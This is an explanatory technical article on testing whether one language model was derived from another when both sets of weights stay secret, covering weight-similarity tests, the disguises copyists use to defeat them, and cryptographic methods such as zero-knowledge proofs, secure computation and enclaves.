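# Testing whether one AI model descends from another when both sets of weights stay secret

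## What it means to compare two secret models

A lineage test checks whether one AI model descends from another, or both from a common ancestor. Many of the strongest tests use the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. Companies often keep their weights secret, and two companies in a dispute over copying have strong reason to continue. Cryptographers and chip designers have developed several ways to compute on data without its owners disclosing it, which might make it possible to test descent while both models' weights stay secret.

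Suppose a company trains a model at great expense and sells access to it only through an online service. An intruder copies the weights. Months later a competitor opens a similar service, and the company (the claimant) alleges that the competitor (the respondent) built it by fine-tuning the stolen weights. The respondent says it trained its model from scratch. The claimant can prove its allegation by comparing the two sets of weights, but then it has to show its own to a court, to experts and perhaps to the respondent. The respondent could clear itself with the same comparison, but it would have to reveal its weights too.

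*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes theft of this kind, in which the thief runs the copied model behind a public interface and controls everything an outsider sees of it. It also points out that if an accusation alone could force an owner to reveal a model's weights, people would make false accusations to steal them. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls the demand that both sides reveal their parameters "unacceptable in many cases".

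### Weights and what people do to them

A language model is a long series of matrix multiplications with simple non-linear steps in between, and the weights are the entries of the matrices. A model with seven billion weights, small by current standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes weights as the parameters that encode an AI's "core intelligence". Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without its maker's help.

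Making the file is expensive, and a thief avoids that expense. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, said in an interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that almost half his job goes into "protecting that one file". Some developers publish their weights for download. Their models are called open-weight, and the others are called closed.

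Several operations turn existing weights into a new model. Fine-tuning continues training on new data and usually changes each weight only a little. Zeng and colleagues put all of a model's weights into one long vector and measured the cosine similarity between models' vectors, which is 100% when two vectors point the same way. Ten models built on Meta's LLaMA-7B scored above 99.5% against it, and four separately trained models scored below 2%. Pruning removes weights, channels or whole layers that contribute little. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Pruning and merging need no new data, as NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, notes, so a copyist can apply them with few resources.

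In distillation, a developer puts questions to a "teacher" model, collects its answers and trains a "student" model to imitate them. This doesn't use the teacher's weights, so the developer need not have seen them. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

### Descent, defined

The question "Was this model fine-tuned from that one?" is ambiguous. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, observe that people use "fine-tuning" for updating every weight, for updating a few layers while the rest stay frozen, and for training a small add-on. They add that the EU's AI Act attaches obligations to fine-tuning without defining the term technically. Other definitions are too narrow. *Attesting Model Lineage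 by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) cites an earlier one that requires a child model to perform well on its new task, which would exclude a stolen model that was fine-tuned badly.

Model B descends from model A if someone produced B's weights, or the weights of some component of B, by modifying A's weights. Further training, pruning, rounding and averaging all count as modification, and so does any sequence of them. Using A's outputs as training data does not count.

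*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines mathematically what it means for two models to be independent. Let *T* stand for everything in a training run except the starting weights, including the data, their order and the settings. A run turns starting weights θ⁰ into finished weights θ = *T*(θ⁰). Two models are independent if θ_A = *T*₁(θ_A⁰) and θ_B = *T*₂(θ_B⁰), where θ_A⁰ and θ_B⁰ are separate random draws. In the simplest case of descent, θ_B = *T*(θ_A). The paper's tests can reject the hypothesis that two models are independent. That hypothesis is symmetric, whereas descent has a direction.

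Zhu and colleagues class a distilled model as independent of its teacher if the two started from separate random weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) uses the same rule in its benchmark, which counts distilled students as negatives, along with unrelated models. Statistically, a student does depend on its teacher, but only through the teacher's answers, which stay the same however the teacher's internal units are numbered. The numbering therefore leaves no imprint on the student, and the tests of Zhu and colleagues work by detecting a shared numbering.

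Measurements agree with the rule. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) computes a distance between two models from their weights alone, on a scale from 0 to about 1.571. The median distance between student and teacher was 1.568, the same as for unrelated models, though Ritch had only four such pairs. The median distance between a student and the base model it was trained from was 0.478. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, for example, started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math and were trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, so they descend from Qwen and not from R1. A claimant who alleges distillation needs a test of behaviour instead. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports one that gave a positive signal for two of these models and for all twelve later models built on them.

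Suppose the claimant and respondent both fine-tuned the same public model. Their models are siblings. Neither descends from the other, but they are not independent. Zhu and colleagues count every pair within one family tree as related, so a positive result would be correct, but it would not prove that the respondent's model descends from the claimant's.

The public ancestor partly solves this problem, because one can measure the distances between all three models. If the respondent started from the claimant's model, that model lies between the ancestor and the respondent's, so the longest distance should be from the ancestor to the respondent's model. If the two disputed models are siblings, the ancestor lies between them, and the longest distance should be the one separating them. Ritch tested this on models with documented histories. The distances were in the right order for 81% of 52 direct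 lines of descent and for 75% of 165 sibling pairs with their common parent. That is accurate enough to be useful for mapping a public repository, but it is poor evidence for an accusation of theft. Without a known ancestor, Ritch's distance cannot show which party copied the other.

A model may reuse only some of another model's layers. StripedHyena-Nous-7B contains some layers from Mistral-7B and others unrelated to it. Meta made Llama 3.2-1B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B and then distilling at length. The definition covers both cases because it applies to components, but a single score for the whole model can miss the relationship. Ritch's distance between the two Llama models was 1.565, about the same as between unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues compared the same two models layer by layer and identified which layers of the larger model the smaller model's layers came from. Even deleting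 layers without changing the rest raises the distance, which went from 0 to 0.388 when Ritch removed four of a model's 28 layers.

A claimant should therefore say which part of its model it believes the respondent took. No similarity score can determine how much reuse amounts to wrongful copying, which is a matter for a licence or a court.

### Four tools for computing on secrets

A **commitment** works like a sealed envelope left with a notary. The owner of a secret publishes a short value computed from it. Nobody can work out the secret from the value (the commitment is hiding), and the owner cannot later produce a different secret that fits the value (the commitment is binding). For weights, the value can be a few dozen bytes long. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a Merkle root. Software splits the weights into blocks, computes a hash (a kind of digital checksum) of each block, then hashes the hashes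 together until one remains. If two companies compared their hashes, they would learn only whether their files are identical, because changing one weight yields a completely different hash, and anyone who copied a model will have changed at least one. But a dated commitment establishes who held which weights when, which helps determine which model descends from the other.

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement about a secret is true and reveals nothing else. For example, suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him, and a friend wants to convince him that their colours differ. He puts the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped. Someone who sees the colours is right every time, but someone guessing is right half the time and gets through twenty rounds about once in a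 million attempts. At the end, the man is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red. Modern versions don't need this back-and-forth, because the prover runs a program on secret data and publishes a proof that anyone can check against a commitment to those data. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT* (2025), want providers to use such proofs to show customers that an answer came from the promised model, not a cheaper one. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using them for lineage, with the owner proving that a published fingerprint, a short summary of the model, came from its private weights.

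**Secure computation** lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Suppose three colleagues want to know their average salary. Each splits her salary into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each then adds the three numbers she holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total of the salaries, and nobody can work out a colleague's salary from the numbers exchanged. With only two colleagues, no cryptography can keep the salaries secret, because anyone who knows the average and her own salary can work out the other one.

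An **enclave** is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and is designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, though the owner can still shut it down. Before the parties send anything in, the chip issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running in the enclave. Two companies could inspect a comparison program, check the attestation, each send in their encrypted weights, and receive only the verdict. They would not have to trust each other, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's security.

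### Who holds what

Which tool fits depends on who has access to which weights.

If one of the models is public, only the other model's weights need protection, and their owner can run the whole comparison alone. For example, a company accused of building on an open-weight model against its licence can download that model, compute the similarity score on its own machines and attach a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the score correctly.

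One party may also hold both secret models. For example, a developer may want to show a regulator or a customer that the model now in service is a fine-tuned version of one that passed inspection. A single prover is enough here too. *ZKPROV* (2025), a scheme for proving which data went into a model, includes a step of this sort, in which the provider commits to the differences between the base model and the fine-tuned one, layer by layer, and proves that they are correct. To establish descent, the provider must also prove that the differences are small, because any two matrices of the same size have a difference.

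In the dispute over the stolen model, each party holds one of the two models, so neither can compute the score alone. A zero-knowledge proof by itself does not help, because the prover would have to know both sets of weights. The parties can instead run a secure computation together, or entrust both models to a neutral examiner or an enclave. Zeng and colleagues propose another way, in which each owner privately computes a fingerprint of its own model, publishes it and proves that it was computed correctly. Anyone can then compare the two fingerprints, but publishing them permanently reveals something about each model. They judged the raw numbers behind the fingerprint too revealing to publish, so they turned them into an image first.

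### The argument in six premises

The case for settling such disputes behind closed doors runs as follows. Two parties can establish whether one secret model descends from another, without disclosing either, if:

1. A valid test exists. Its score must separate descendants from unrelated models, including descendants that a copyist has tried to disguise.
2. The parties can compute that test privately, by a proof, by joint computation or inside a protected machine.
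3. The inputs are genuine. The weights that go into the test must be those of the models in dispute.
4. The output gives away little beyond the answer.
5. The cost is bearable for models of the size that people fight over.
6. The parties accept the procedure beforehand and the verdict afterwards.

The first premise has the most research behind it. *modelDNA* (2026) counts at least ten papers since 2024 on signals that survive fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization. But most of that work concerns public models whose makers had nothing to hide, and Ritch did not test the *Spanner* distance against anyone trying to defeat it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects that people can get around such techniques with some effort but still considers them useful, much as fingerprints are in criminal investigations.

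The premises also fail in different ways. If the test is too expensive or one side refuses to take part, no test happens. If the output leaks, it reveals information the procedure was meant to protect. An invalid test or a false input is worse, because the proofs still check but the verdict is wrong. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst error a lineage tool can make. With secret weights, the opposite error is also easy to arrange. A respondent that has copied a model can train a second one independently, commit to that one and pass every check with it. The commitment binds the respondent only to the model it committed to, which may not be the one its customers use.

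Comparing models costs little when the weights are visible. Ritch estimates that comparing every pair among a thousand models, each with eight billion weights, would take about 17 hours and $30 of rented computing, not counting downloads. Proofs and joint computation multiply that cost, and the models in a serious dispute may be far larger.

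## Which tests of descent can be run on hidden weights

A lineage test for hidden weights has to catch disguised copies and run without revealing the weights. Researchers designed nearly all the existing tests for people who can see both sets of weights, so the research has focused mostly on catching disguises. The tests vary widely in how well they suit private computation. Some need little more than multiplication and addition, while others need sorting, optimal matching or full runs of both models.

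### Why a descendant resembles its parent

Fine-tuning a model with only four weights, (3, −1, 2, 0), might change the third weight and produce the descendant (3, −1, 1, 0). Their cosine similarity is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is 9 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 12 and the lengths are √14 and √11, so the cosine is 12/√154, or about 0.97. For an unrelated model with weights (0, 2, 1, 3), the dot product is 0 − 2 + 2 + 0 = 0, so the cosine is 0.

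With billions of weights instead of four, the products nearly always come close to cancelling. The cosine of two random vectors with *n* entries is typically around 1/√*n*, which is about 0.00001 for seven billion weights. The four separately trained models that Zeng and colleagues compared with LLaMA-7B scored between 0.003 and 0.015. These scores are hundreds of times higher than chance would give, so the weights of separately trained models do have something in common.

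Descendants score far higher because a model's weights change less as training goes on. Zeng and colleagues trained a small model for 360,000 steps and compared versions saved 50,000 steps apart. The cosine was 56% between the versions from steps 10,000 and 60,000, and 94% between the last two versions. Fine-tuning starts from the final weights and usually takes far fewer steps, so it changes them only a little.

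To test whether a copyist could deliberately move a model's weights away from the original's, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with a penalty for staying similar to the original. By the time the cosine similarity had fallen to about 80%, the average score on eight standard benchmarks was about 33%, close to guessing. Retraining is therefore a poor way to hide a copy, but there are better ways that need no training.

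### Disguises that leave the model's behaviour unchanged

Suppose the four numbers (3, −1, 2, 0) are the incoming weights of four hidden units, which are the intermediate values inside a layer. Each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. The layer adds up the four results, so their order doesn't matter. Someone who copies the model can reorder the units so that the incoming weights become (0, 3, 2, −1), reorder the outgoing weights to match, and get the same output for every input. But the cosine similarity between the new and original incoming weights is 1/14, or about 0.07, so a naive comparison would classify a perfect copy as unrelated.

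Each of Llama-2-7B's 32 blocks has a layer with 11,008 such units, and a copyist can shuffle the units in each layer separately. *Training Leaves Traces* reports that, for fine-tuned versions of four public models, this shuffling removed more than 93% of the cosine similarity with the base model in every case.

There are other disguises of this kind:

- **Rescaling.** With some non-linear functions, a copyist can multiply a unit's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten.
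- **Mixing the attention matrices.** Attention is the part of a model that relates words to each other. Its "query" and "key" matrices affect the output only through their product *W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ, so multiplying *W*_Q by any invertible matrix *C* and *W*_K by the transposed inverse of *C* changes both without changing the product.
- **Rotation.** The layers pass information to each other as long vectors. A copyist can rotate the coordinate system of those vectors and adjust all the matrices accordingly.

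### A permutation test with exact p-values

Zhu and colleagues turned the numbering of hidden units into evidence. Their null hypothesis is that the two models, A and B, are independent. Before training, the numbering of the units is arbitrary, because every unit's weights come from the same distribution. The usual training algorithms treat all units alike, so training from a shuffled start gives a shuffled version of the same finished model. A shuffled copy of A is therefore exactly as probable as A itself. The test works as follows:

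1. Compute any measure of similarity between A and B.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and compute the similarity again. Do this 99 times.
3. Count the shuffled copies that score at least as high as the original A, add one and divide by 100. This is the p-value.

If A and B are independent, the original and its 99 shuffled copies are equally likely to rank first, so the original does so 1% of the time. If B descends from A, its units still have A's numbering, and the original ranks above every shuffled copy.

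The p-value is exact, so reporting descent at a threshold of 0.01 will wrongly accuse 1% of independent models, whatever data either party used. The proof assumes nothing about how the respondent trained B, which is useful when the respondent's account is in dispute. It assumes that A's training treated all units alike and that nobody renumbered A's units after seeing B. A claimant who could see B could renumber A's units to match B's and produce a false positive, which is one reason for both parties to commit to their weights before the test.

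With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and each further shuffle means another comparison. For much smaller p-values, Zhu and colleagues match the hidden units directly:

1. Take the same weight matrix from a block of each model. Each row belongs to one hidden unit.
2. Compute the cosine between every row of A's matrix and every row of B's.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of rows with the highest total similarity. Mathematicians call this the linear assignment problem.
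4. Measure with a rank correlation whether the pairing sends unit 1 to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on. For independent models the pairing is a random order, so statistical theory gives the p-value without any shuffling.
5. Combine the p-values of all the blocks into one by adding their logarithms (Fisher's method).

They tried this on 21 public models with the same architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are from the same family and 141 are independent. All 69 related pairs got a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number a computer's standard format can hold. One of these descendants, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion further tokens (word fragments), more than a third of Llama 2's original training. The p-values of the independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. At a larger scale, the method confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the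 French company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differ more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models do.

A good test should also avoid flagging models that are similar for reasons other than descent. Zhu and colleagues trained two seven-billion-weight models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They ran their tests at four points during training, and the p-values were again widely spread. The lowest was 0.027.

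### Matching twice to defeat renumbering

A copyist can defeat the exact tests by shuffling B's hidden units, which destroys the numbering the two models share. The p-value remains valid, because the test still won't wrongly flag independent models too often, but the test no longer detects the copy.

Zhu and colleagues answer this with a second test. In most current language models, each hidden unit has a row in a "gate" matrix and a row in an "up" matrix, and the layer multiplies the values these rows produce. Someone who renumbers a copy's units has to move both rows together, or the model breaks. The test therefore pairs A's units with B's twice, once by gate values and once by up values, and checks whether the pairings agree. They agree if B is a shuffled copy, because both recover the same shuffle, and are unrelated if the models are independent. Getting the gate and up values requires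 running sample text through both models.

This double-matching test doesn't give exact p-values, but its output on the 141 independent pairs was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so it behaves like a p-value in practice. For every related pair, the output was essentially zero. Zhu and colleagues also tried to defeat the test by replacing one layer of a Llama 2 descendant with a new layer, twice as wide, that they trained from scratch to imitate the old one. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn. The output stayed below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for 31 layers and was about 10⁻²⁶ for the other, where the new layer imitated the old one poorly.

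That is good evidence but not proof, because nobody can list all the ways to rewrite a model without changing its behaviour. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they only conjecture that the gate and up rows must move together.

### Products in which the disguises cancel

Zeng and colleagues avoid matching altogether. They multiply matrices in such an order that the disguises cancel. For one layer, their three invariant terms are:

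- *M*_a = *X W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ *X*ᵀ
- *M*_b = *X W*_V *W*_O *X*ᵀ
- *M*_f = *X W*₁ *W*₂ *X*ᵀ

*W*_V and *W*_O are the other two attention matrices, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ hold the incoming and outgoing weights of the hidden units. *X* holds the embeddings of selected tokens, the vectors that represent those tokens inside the model.

Suppose a copyist renumbers the coordinates with a permutation matrix *P* and mixes the attention matrices with *C*. Then *X* becomes *XP*, *W*_Q becomes *P*⁻¹*W*_Q*C*, and *W*_Kᵀ becomes *C*⁻¹*W*_Kᵀ*P*. In the product, *P* cancels with *P*⁻¹ and *C* with *C*⁻¹. The last *P* cancels with the *P*ᵀ from *X*ᵀ, because a permutation matrix's transpose is its inverse. *M*_a is therefore unchanged, and the other two terms are unchanged for the same reason.

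Zeng and colleagues use the 4,096 rarest tokens that appear in a large standard text collection, because later training changes their embeddings least. Each term is a 4,096 by 4,096 table whatever the model's size, so the test can compare models of different widths. It uses only the last two layers, which gives six tables per model, and the similarity score is the cosine between the two models' tables.

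The average score was 99.56% for 14 descendants of seven base models. Thirteen descendants of LLaMA-7B had been changed more heavily, including by further training in new languages, and the average over all pairs in that family was 94.14%. The lowest score against LLaMA-7B itself was 82.56%, for the bilingual model BiLLa. The average across 28 models listed as independently trained was 0.38%.

Zhu and colleagues found a way to alter a copied model so that these terms fail to identify it. Models rescale the vectors between layers with learned factors, one per coordinate, and the three products leave these factors out. A copyist can rotate the coordinates, move the old factors into the neighbouring matrices and replace them with arbitrary new ones. When Zhu and colleagues did this to Llama-2-7B, its outputs didn't change, but its three terms matched the original's by only 8%, 9% and 10%. One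 independently trained model scored higher on the first term, at 13%. The double-matching test still identified the rotated copy.

The weakness looks fixable. Multiplying the scale factors back into the products, right after *X*, cancels the rotation by the same algebra as before, but neither paper tests that version.

### Later methods

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is from the same research group and appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference. Its method solves an assignment problem to recover the renumbering and undoes it. It then compares weight matrices using centred kernel alignment, a measure that doesn't change when someone rotates the coordinates. It made no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. The related pairs included models that had gone through long further training, reinforcement learning or pruning.

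The centred residual signatures of *Training Leaves Traces* return to products that cancel. For each block, the method multiplies the outgoing matrix by the incoming one, *M* = *W*_out *W*_in, so renumbering and rescaling of the hidden units disappear. But these products look somewhat alike in all trained models. Each block adds a correction to its input, and training gives the product a strong component along the identity matrix whether or not the models are related. The method therefore removes that component first:

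1. Subtract from each diagonal entry of *M* the average of the diagonal.
2. Scale the result to length one. This is the block's signature.
3. Compute the dot product of every signature of A with every signature of B.
4. Pair up the blocks so that the total is highest, and average the similarity over the pairs.

The first step matters. On small GPT-2 models, it reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

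The main measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. It was 1.0 on 52 pairs of very small networks and on 45 pairs of GPT-2 models with 30 million weights. The lowest-scoring GPT-2 descendant, which had 70% of its weights pruned, scored 0.855, while no unrelated GPT-2 model scored above 0.004. Distilled students that started from random weights scored about 0.002, like other independent models.

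The results varied more on public models. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B scored above 0.99 against it, but CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independent models of the same shape scored 0.0004 or less.

The method has three weaknesses that matter in a dispute:

- It works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same width, so it can't link Llama 3.2-1B to the larger model it came from.
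- In very small networks, an attacker who trained the signature away reached the level of unrelated models at a cost of only 1.5% in performance. Going reliably below that level cost 12%. Larger models may be harder or easier to attack.
- Rotation destroys the signature. *Training Leaves Traces* argues that learned scale factors prevent a copyist from rotating Llama-type models, but the construction of Zhu and colleagues gets around exactly that obstacle. A copy rotated their way would probably escape, though neither paper tried it.

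Some other recent papers, including *Who Built This Model?* (2026) and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), use the spectra of weight matrices. A matrix's singular values describe how strongly it stretches space in different directions. They stay the same under renumbering and rotation but change under rescaling. When *Training Leaves Traces* applied a simple distance between singular values to rescaled copies, the AUROC fell to 0, meaning every descendant looked less related than every unrelated model. More elaborate spectral methods may do better.

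### Refusal vectors

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* takes its fingerprint from a running model. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research found that refusal corresponds to a particular direction in a model's internal values. To extract this direction:

1. Run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model.
2. At each layer, record the internal vector at the last token of each prompt, and average the vectors within each set.
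3. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the difference to length one.
4. Average these directions over the middle layers and scale again.

The result is one vector of a few thousand numbers, and the similarity score is the cosine between two such vectors. About 500 prompts are enough for a stable result.

Xu and Sheng, who devised the method, tested it on seven base models with 2 to 70 billion weights. Versions with rounded weights scored at least 0.966 against their parents, fine-tuned versions 0.68 to 0.93, and merged models 0.67 to 0.79. Scores for independent models averaged less than 0.01 in absolute value. The method also picked the right family out of six for all 76 descendants in a larger trial.

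The test did worse on heavily altered models. A pruned descendant of Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.3 against other members of its family. Two models with deliberately broken safety training scored about 0.5 against their originals.

The method also has the coordinate problem. If a copyist renumbers or rotates the coordinates between layers, the refusal vector changes in the same way as every other internal vector. Its cosine with the original should then drop sharply, even though the model still refuses the same requests. The only deliberate attacks the paper tests are attempts to break the safety training. A respondent who controls the weights could apply a rotation within minutes, so refusal vectors are better suited to honest record-keeping than to accusations of theft.

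### Where to put the threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, so someone has to set the threshold above which it counts as evidence of descent. Many published results don't use a threshold. Zeng and colleagues matched all 51 descendants in their collection to the right parent, but by choosing the most similar of 18 base models. In a dispute there may be no list of candidates, and the test must allow for the possibility that no candidate is the parent.

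Descent is hard to decide because independent models can have similarity scores far from zero. In a table of 28 independent models, the average score was 0.38%, but OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B scored 46.29% against each other, GPT-2 Large and Cerebras-GPT-1.3B scored 18.06%, and Falcon-7B and Falcon-180B scored −11.07%.

The outliers remain unexplained, but the shared vocabulary of the models in the first two pairs may contribute. The invariant terms are tables of relations between rare tokens, and two models with the same tokens could learn similar relations. The two OPT models also have the same maker and much the same training data. But a shared vocabulary and shared data are not enough to produce 46%. Zeng and colleagues trained four small models on identical data with an identical vocabulary, changing only the random seed, and those scored 2.1% to 2.4%.

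For the models tested, any threshold between 47% and 82% would separate descendants from the rest. But none of them were pruned, and heavy changes to a copied model's weights may push its score well below 82%. Lowering the threshold to 40% to catch such copies would wrongly classify OPT-30B as a descendant of OPT-6.7B. The claimant and respondent should therefore choose the threshold before they see the score, and base it on independent models that resemble the disputed ones as closely as possible, including models with the same vocabulary.

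The number of models in these trials also limits how precisely anyone can estimate the rate of false accusations. If a method makes no false accusation in 90 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. With 141 trials, the limit is about 2%. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs share models. The 141 independent pairs of Zhu and colleagues come from only 21 models in six families. *Training Leaves Traces* sets its threshold at the highest score among *n* independent models, which guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 1/(*n* + 1). Its Llama 2 trial used seven independent models, so the guaranteed limit is one in eight. The actual rate is probably far lower, since CodeLlama scored hundreds of times higher than any of the seven, but a respondent's lawyer could fairly point out that the guarantee is weak.

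The exact permutation test doesn't have this problem, because each pair of models supplies its own comparison group. The parties could agree on a p-value threshold of one in a billion and know what false positive rate it implies. But they can't use this test with the invariant terms. The test needs a score that changes when someone shuffles the hidden units, and the invariant terms stay the same, which is what protects them against renumbering.

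### What each test requires of a private computation

Adding secret numbers is easy, as in the salary example. Multiplying them takes some communication between the parties. It is much harder to decide which of two secret numbers is larger, because the parties have to work through them bit by bit. Zero-knowledge proofs have similar strengths and weaknesses. Dot products and matrix products therefore suit private computation, while sorting, optimal matching and the non-linear steps of a full model run take much more work.

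How much of the work each owner can do alone also matters. For models the size of Llama-2-7B, the table ranks the tests from least to most work involving both models.

| Test | Each owner computes alone | The parties compute together |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal vectors | Several hundred model runs | One dot product of about 4,000 numbers |
| Invariant terms | Matrix products from two layers | One dot product of about 100 million numbers |
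| Centred residual signatures | One matrix product per block | Up to 1,024 dot products of 17 million numbers, then a matching of 32 blocks |
| Permutation test on the cosine | Shuffled copies of one model | 100 dot products of 7 billion numbers, then 99 comparisons |
| *AWM* | Very little | An optimal matching, then matrix products |
| Hidden-unit matching | Very little | 121 million cosines and a matching of 11,008 units, for each of 32 blocks |
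| Double matching | Model runs on sample text | Two such sets of cosines and matchings for each block |

The ranking changes if the parties don't trust each other's private work. A respondent could submit an invented fingerprint, so it would have to prove that the fingerprint came from its committed weights. The computation needed for that proof depends on the work listed in the middle column. Refusal vectors then become one of the more compute-intensive choices, because the proof has to cover hundreds of model runs. Computing the invariant terms takes about two trillion multiplications, roughly as many as the model performs to process 300 tokens, and involves no non-linear steps.

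Optimal matching is slow even without cryptography. In *Training Leaves Traces*, a method that aligns the hidden units took 388 milliseconds per pair of small GPT-2 models, while the centred signatures took 5 milliseconds. The gap would widen under secure computation, because each step of a matching algorithm depends on the outcomes of earlier comparisons, which the parties must not learn.

The invariant terms are the most practical starting point for proofs and joint computation. Preferably, the test would also include the scale factors once someone has tested that version. The double-matching test has the best record against disguises, but it takes so much computation that it is better suited to an enclave or a neutral examiner, where an ordinary program can run on both sets of weights.

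## Zero-knowledge proofs about committed weights

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone computed a similarity score correctly, but only if that person was able to compute it. In the usual definition, the prover knows secret data *w* that satisfy an agreed relation with a public statement *x*. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies this definition to training decision trees. In a lineage test, *x* would contain the commitments and the score, and *w* would be the weights.

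A single prover can therefore compare two models only if it holds both or if one of them is public.

Watermark proofs have the same limit. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes ZKROWNN, a system for proving that a model contains a secret watermark. The proof shows that running the model on a secret input produces the owner's signature. The prover has to run the model, so a claimant could prove that its own model contains the watermark but not that the respondent's does.

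Publishing fingerprints with proofs is a partial workaround, and only one party needs to publish. If the claimant publishes, the respondent can keep its own fingerprint secret and prove how similar the two fingerprints are.

This leaves three statements that a single prover can make:

- "This published fingerprint comes from my committed weights."
- "My model is close to this base model."
- "I trained my model from a fresh start."

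### A fingerprint image with a proof

In the scheme of Zeng and colleagues, each owner publishes a picture of a dog, and models from the same family get similar dogs. The procedure is:

1. The owner picks a random number *t* and publishes a commitment to the weights, the selected token embeddings *X* and *t*. Including *t* stops outsiders from testing guesses about the weights against the commitment.
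2. The owner computes the invariant terms of the last two layers, which gives six tables.
3. A small neural network, the encoder, turns the six tables into 512 numbers.
4. An image generator called StyleGAN2, trained on photographs of dogs, turns the 512 numbers into a picture.
5. The owner publishes the picture with a proof. The proof shows that the owner knows weights, embeddings and a number *t* that match the commitment, and that they produce these invariant terms and this picture.

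All owners use the same public encoder. Zeng and colleagues trained it for two hours on one graphics card, using products of random matrices and no real models. They trained it to give similar outputs for slightly perturbed copies of the same matrices and dissimilar outputs for independent ones.

They then tested whether people could recognise families from the pictures. In each of 51 questions, 72 college-educated participants saw one descendant's picture and chose the most similar picture from those of 18 base models. Participants were right 94.74% of the time, while guessing would give about 6%. The cosine similarity of the invariant terms had identified all 51 descendants correctly, so turning the terms into pictures loses some information. As in that test, every question had a correct answer among the 18, so the study doesn't show how often people would see a family resemblance between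 unrelated models.

People don't need to judge the pictures. The generator is public, so the owner could publish the 512 numbers and end the proof there. A computer could compare two such lists using a threshold agreed beforehand, and anyone who wanted a picture could generate it.

If one of the models is public, the scheme lets the owner of the secret model compute the cosine similarity between the two models' invariant terms and prove that the result is correct. Anyone with the public model can check the proof without learning the secret weights. If both models are secret, the parties can compare only the models' fingerprints, which is less precise.

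The scheme has two gaps that a copyist could exploit. The listed conditions require the embeddings *X* to match the commitment, but not to come from the model's own embedding table. A copyist could commit to stolen weights together with a random *X*, and the fingerprint would look unrelated to the original. The proof should also show that *X* consists of the table's rows for an agreed list of tokens, which adds little work.

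The other gap arises because only the model's owner sees its architecture. A copyist could add two layers at the end of a stolen model and make their output nearly zero. Each layer adds its output to its input, so the model would behave as before, but the fingerprint would come entirely from the two new layers. An examiner who could see the weights would notice this immediately. Zeng and colleagues analyse only disguises that leave the architecture unchanged. Taking the fingerprint's terms from every layer would reveal the added layers, but for a 32-layer model the matrix computation would grow about sixteenfold.

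It is also unclear whether anyone has produced one of these proofs. The paper describes the computing resources used to train the encoder, extract the terms and run rival methods, but not to generate proofs.

### Hashed refusal vectors

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* proposes a similar scheme for refusal vectors. The owner publishes a short string of bits, called a SimHash, instead of a picture. Everyone uses the same *k* random directions. For each one, the owner records 1 if the direction's dot product with the refusal vector is positive or zero, and 0 otherwise.

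Similar vectors give similar strings. If the angle between two vectors is θ (in radians), their strings differ at each bit with probability θ/π. If *d* of the *k* bits differ, the similarity score is 1 − 2*d*/*k*, which is 1 for identical vectors and about 0 for unrelated ones. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with rounded weights had a cosine of 0.982 with its parent, so its expected score was 0.88. The measured score was 0.875.

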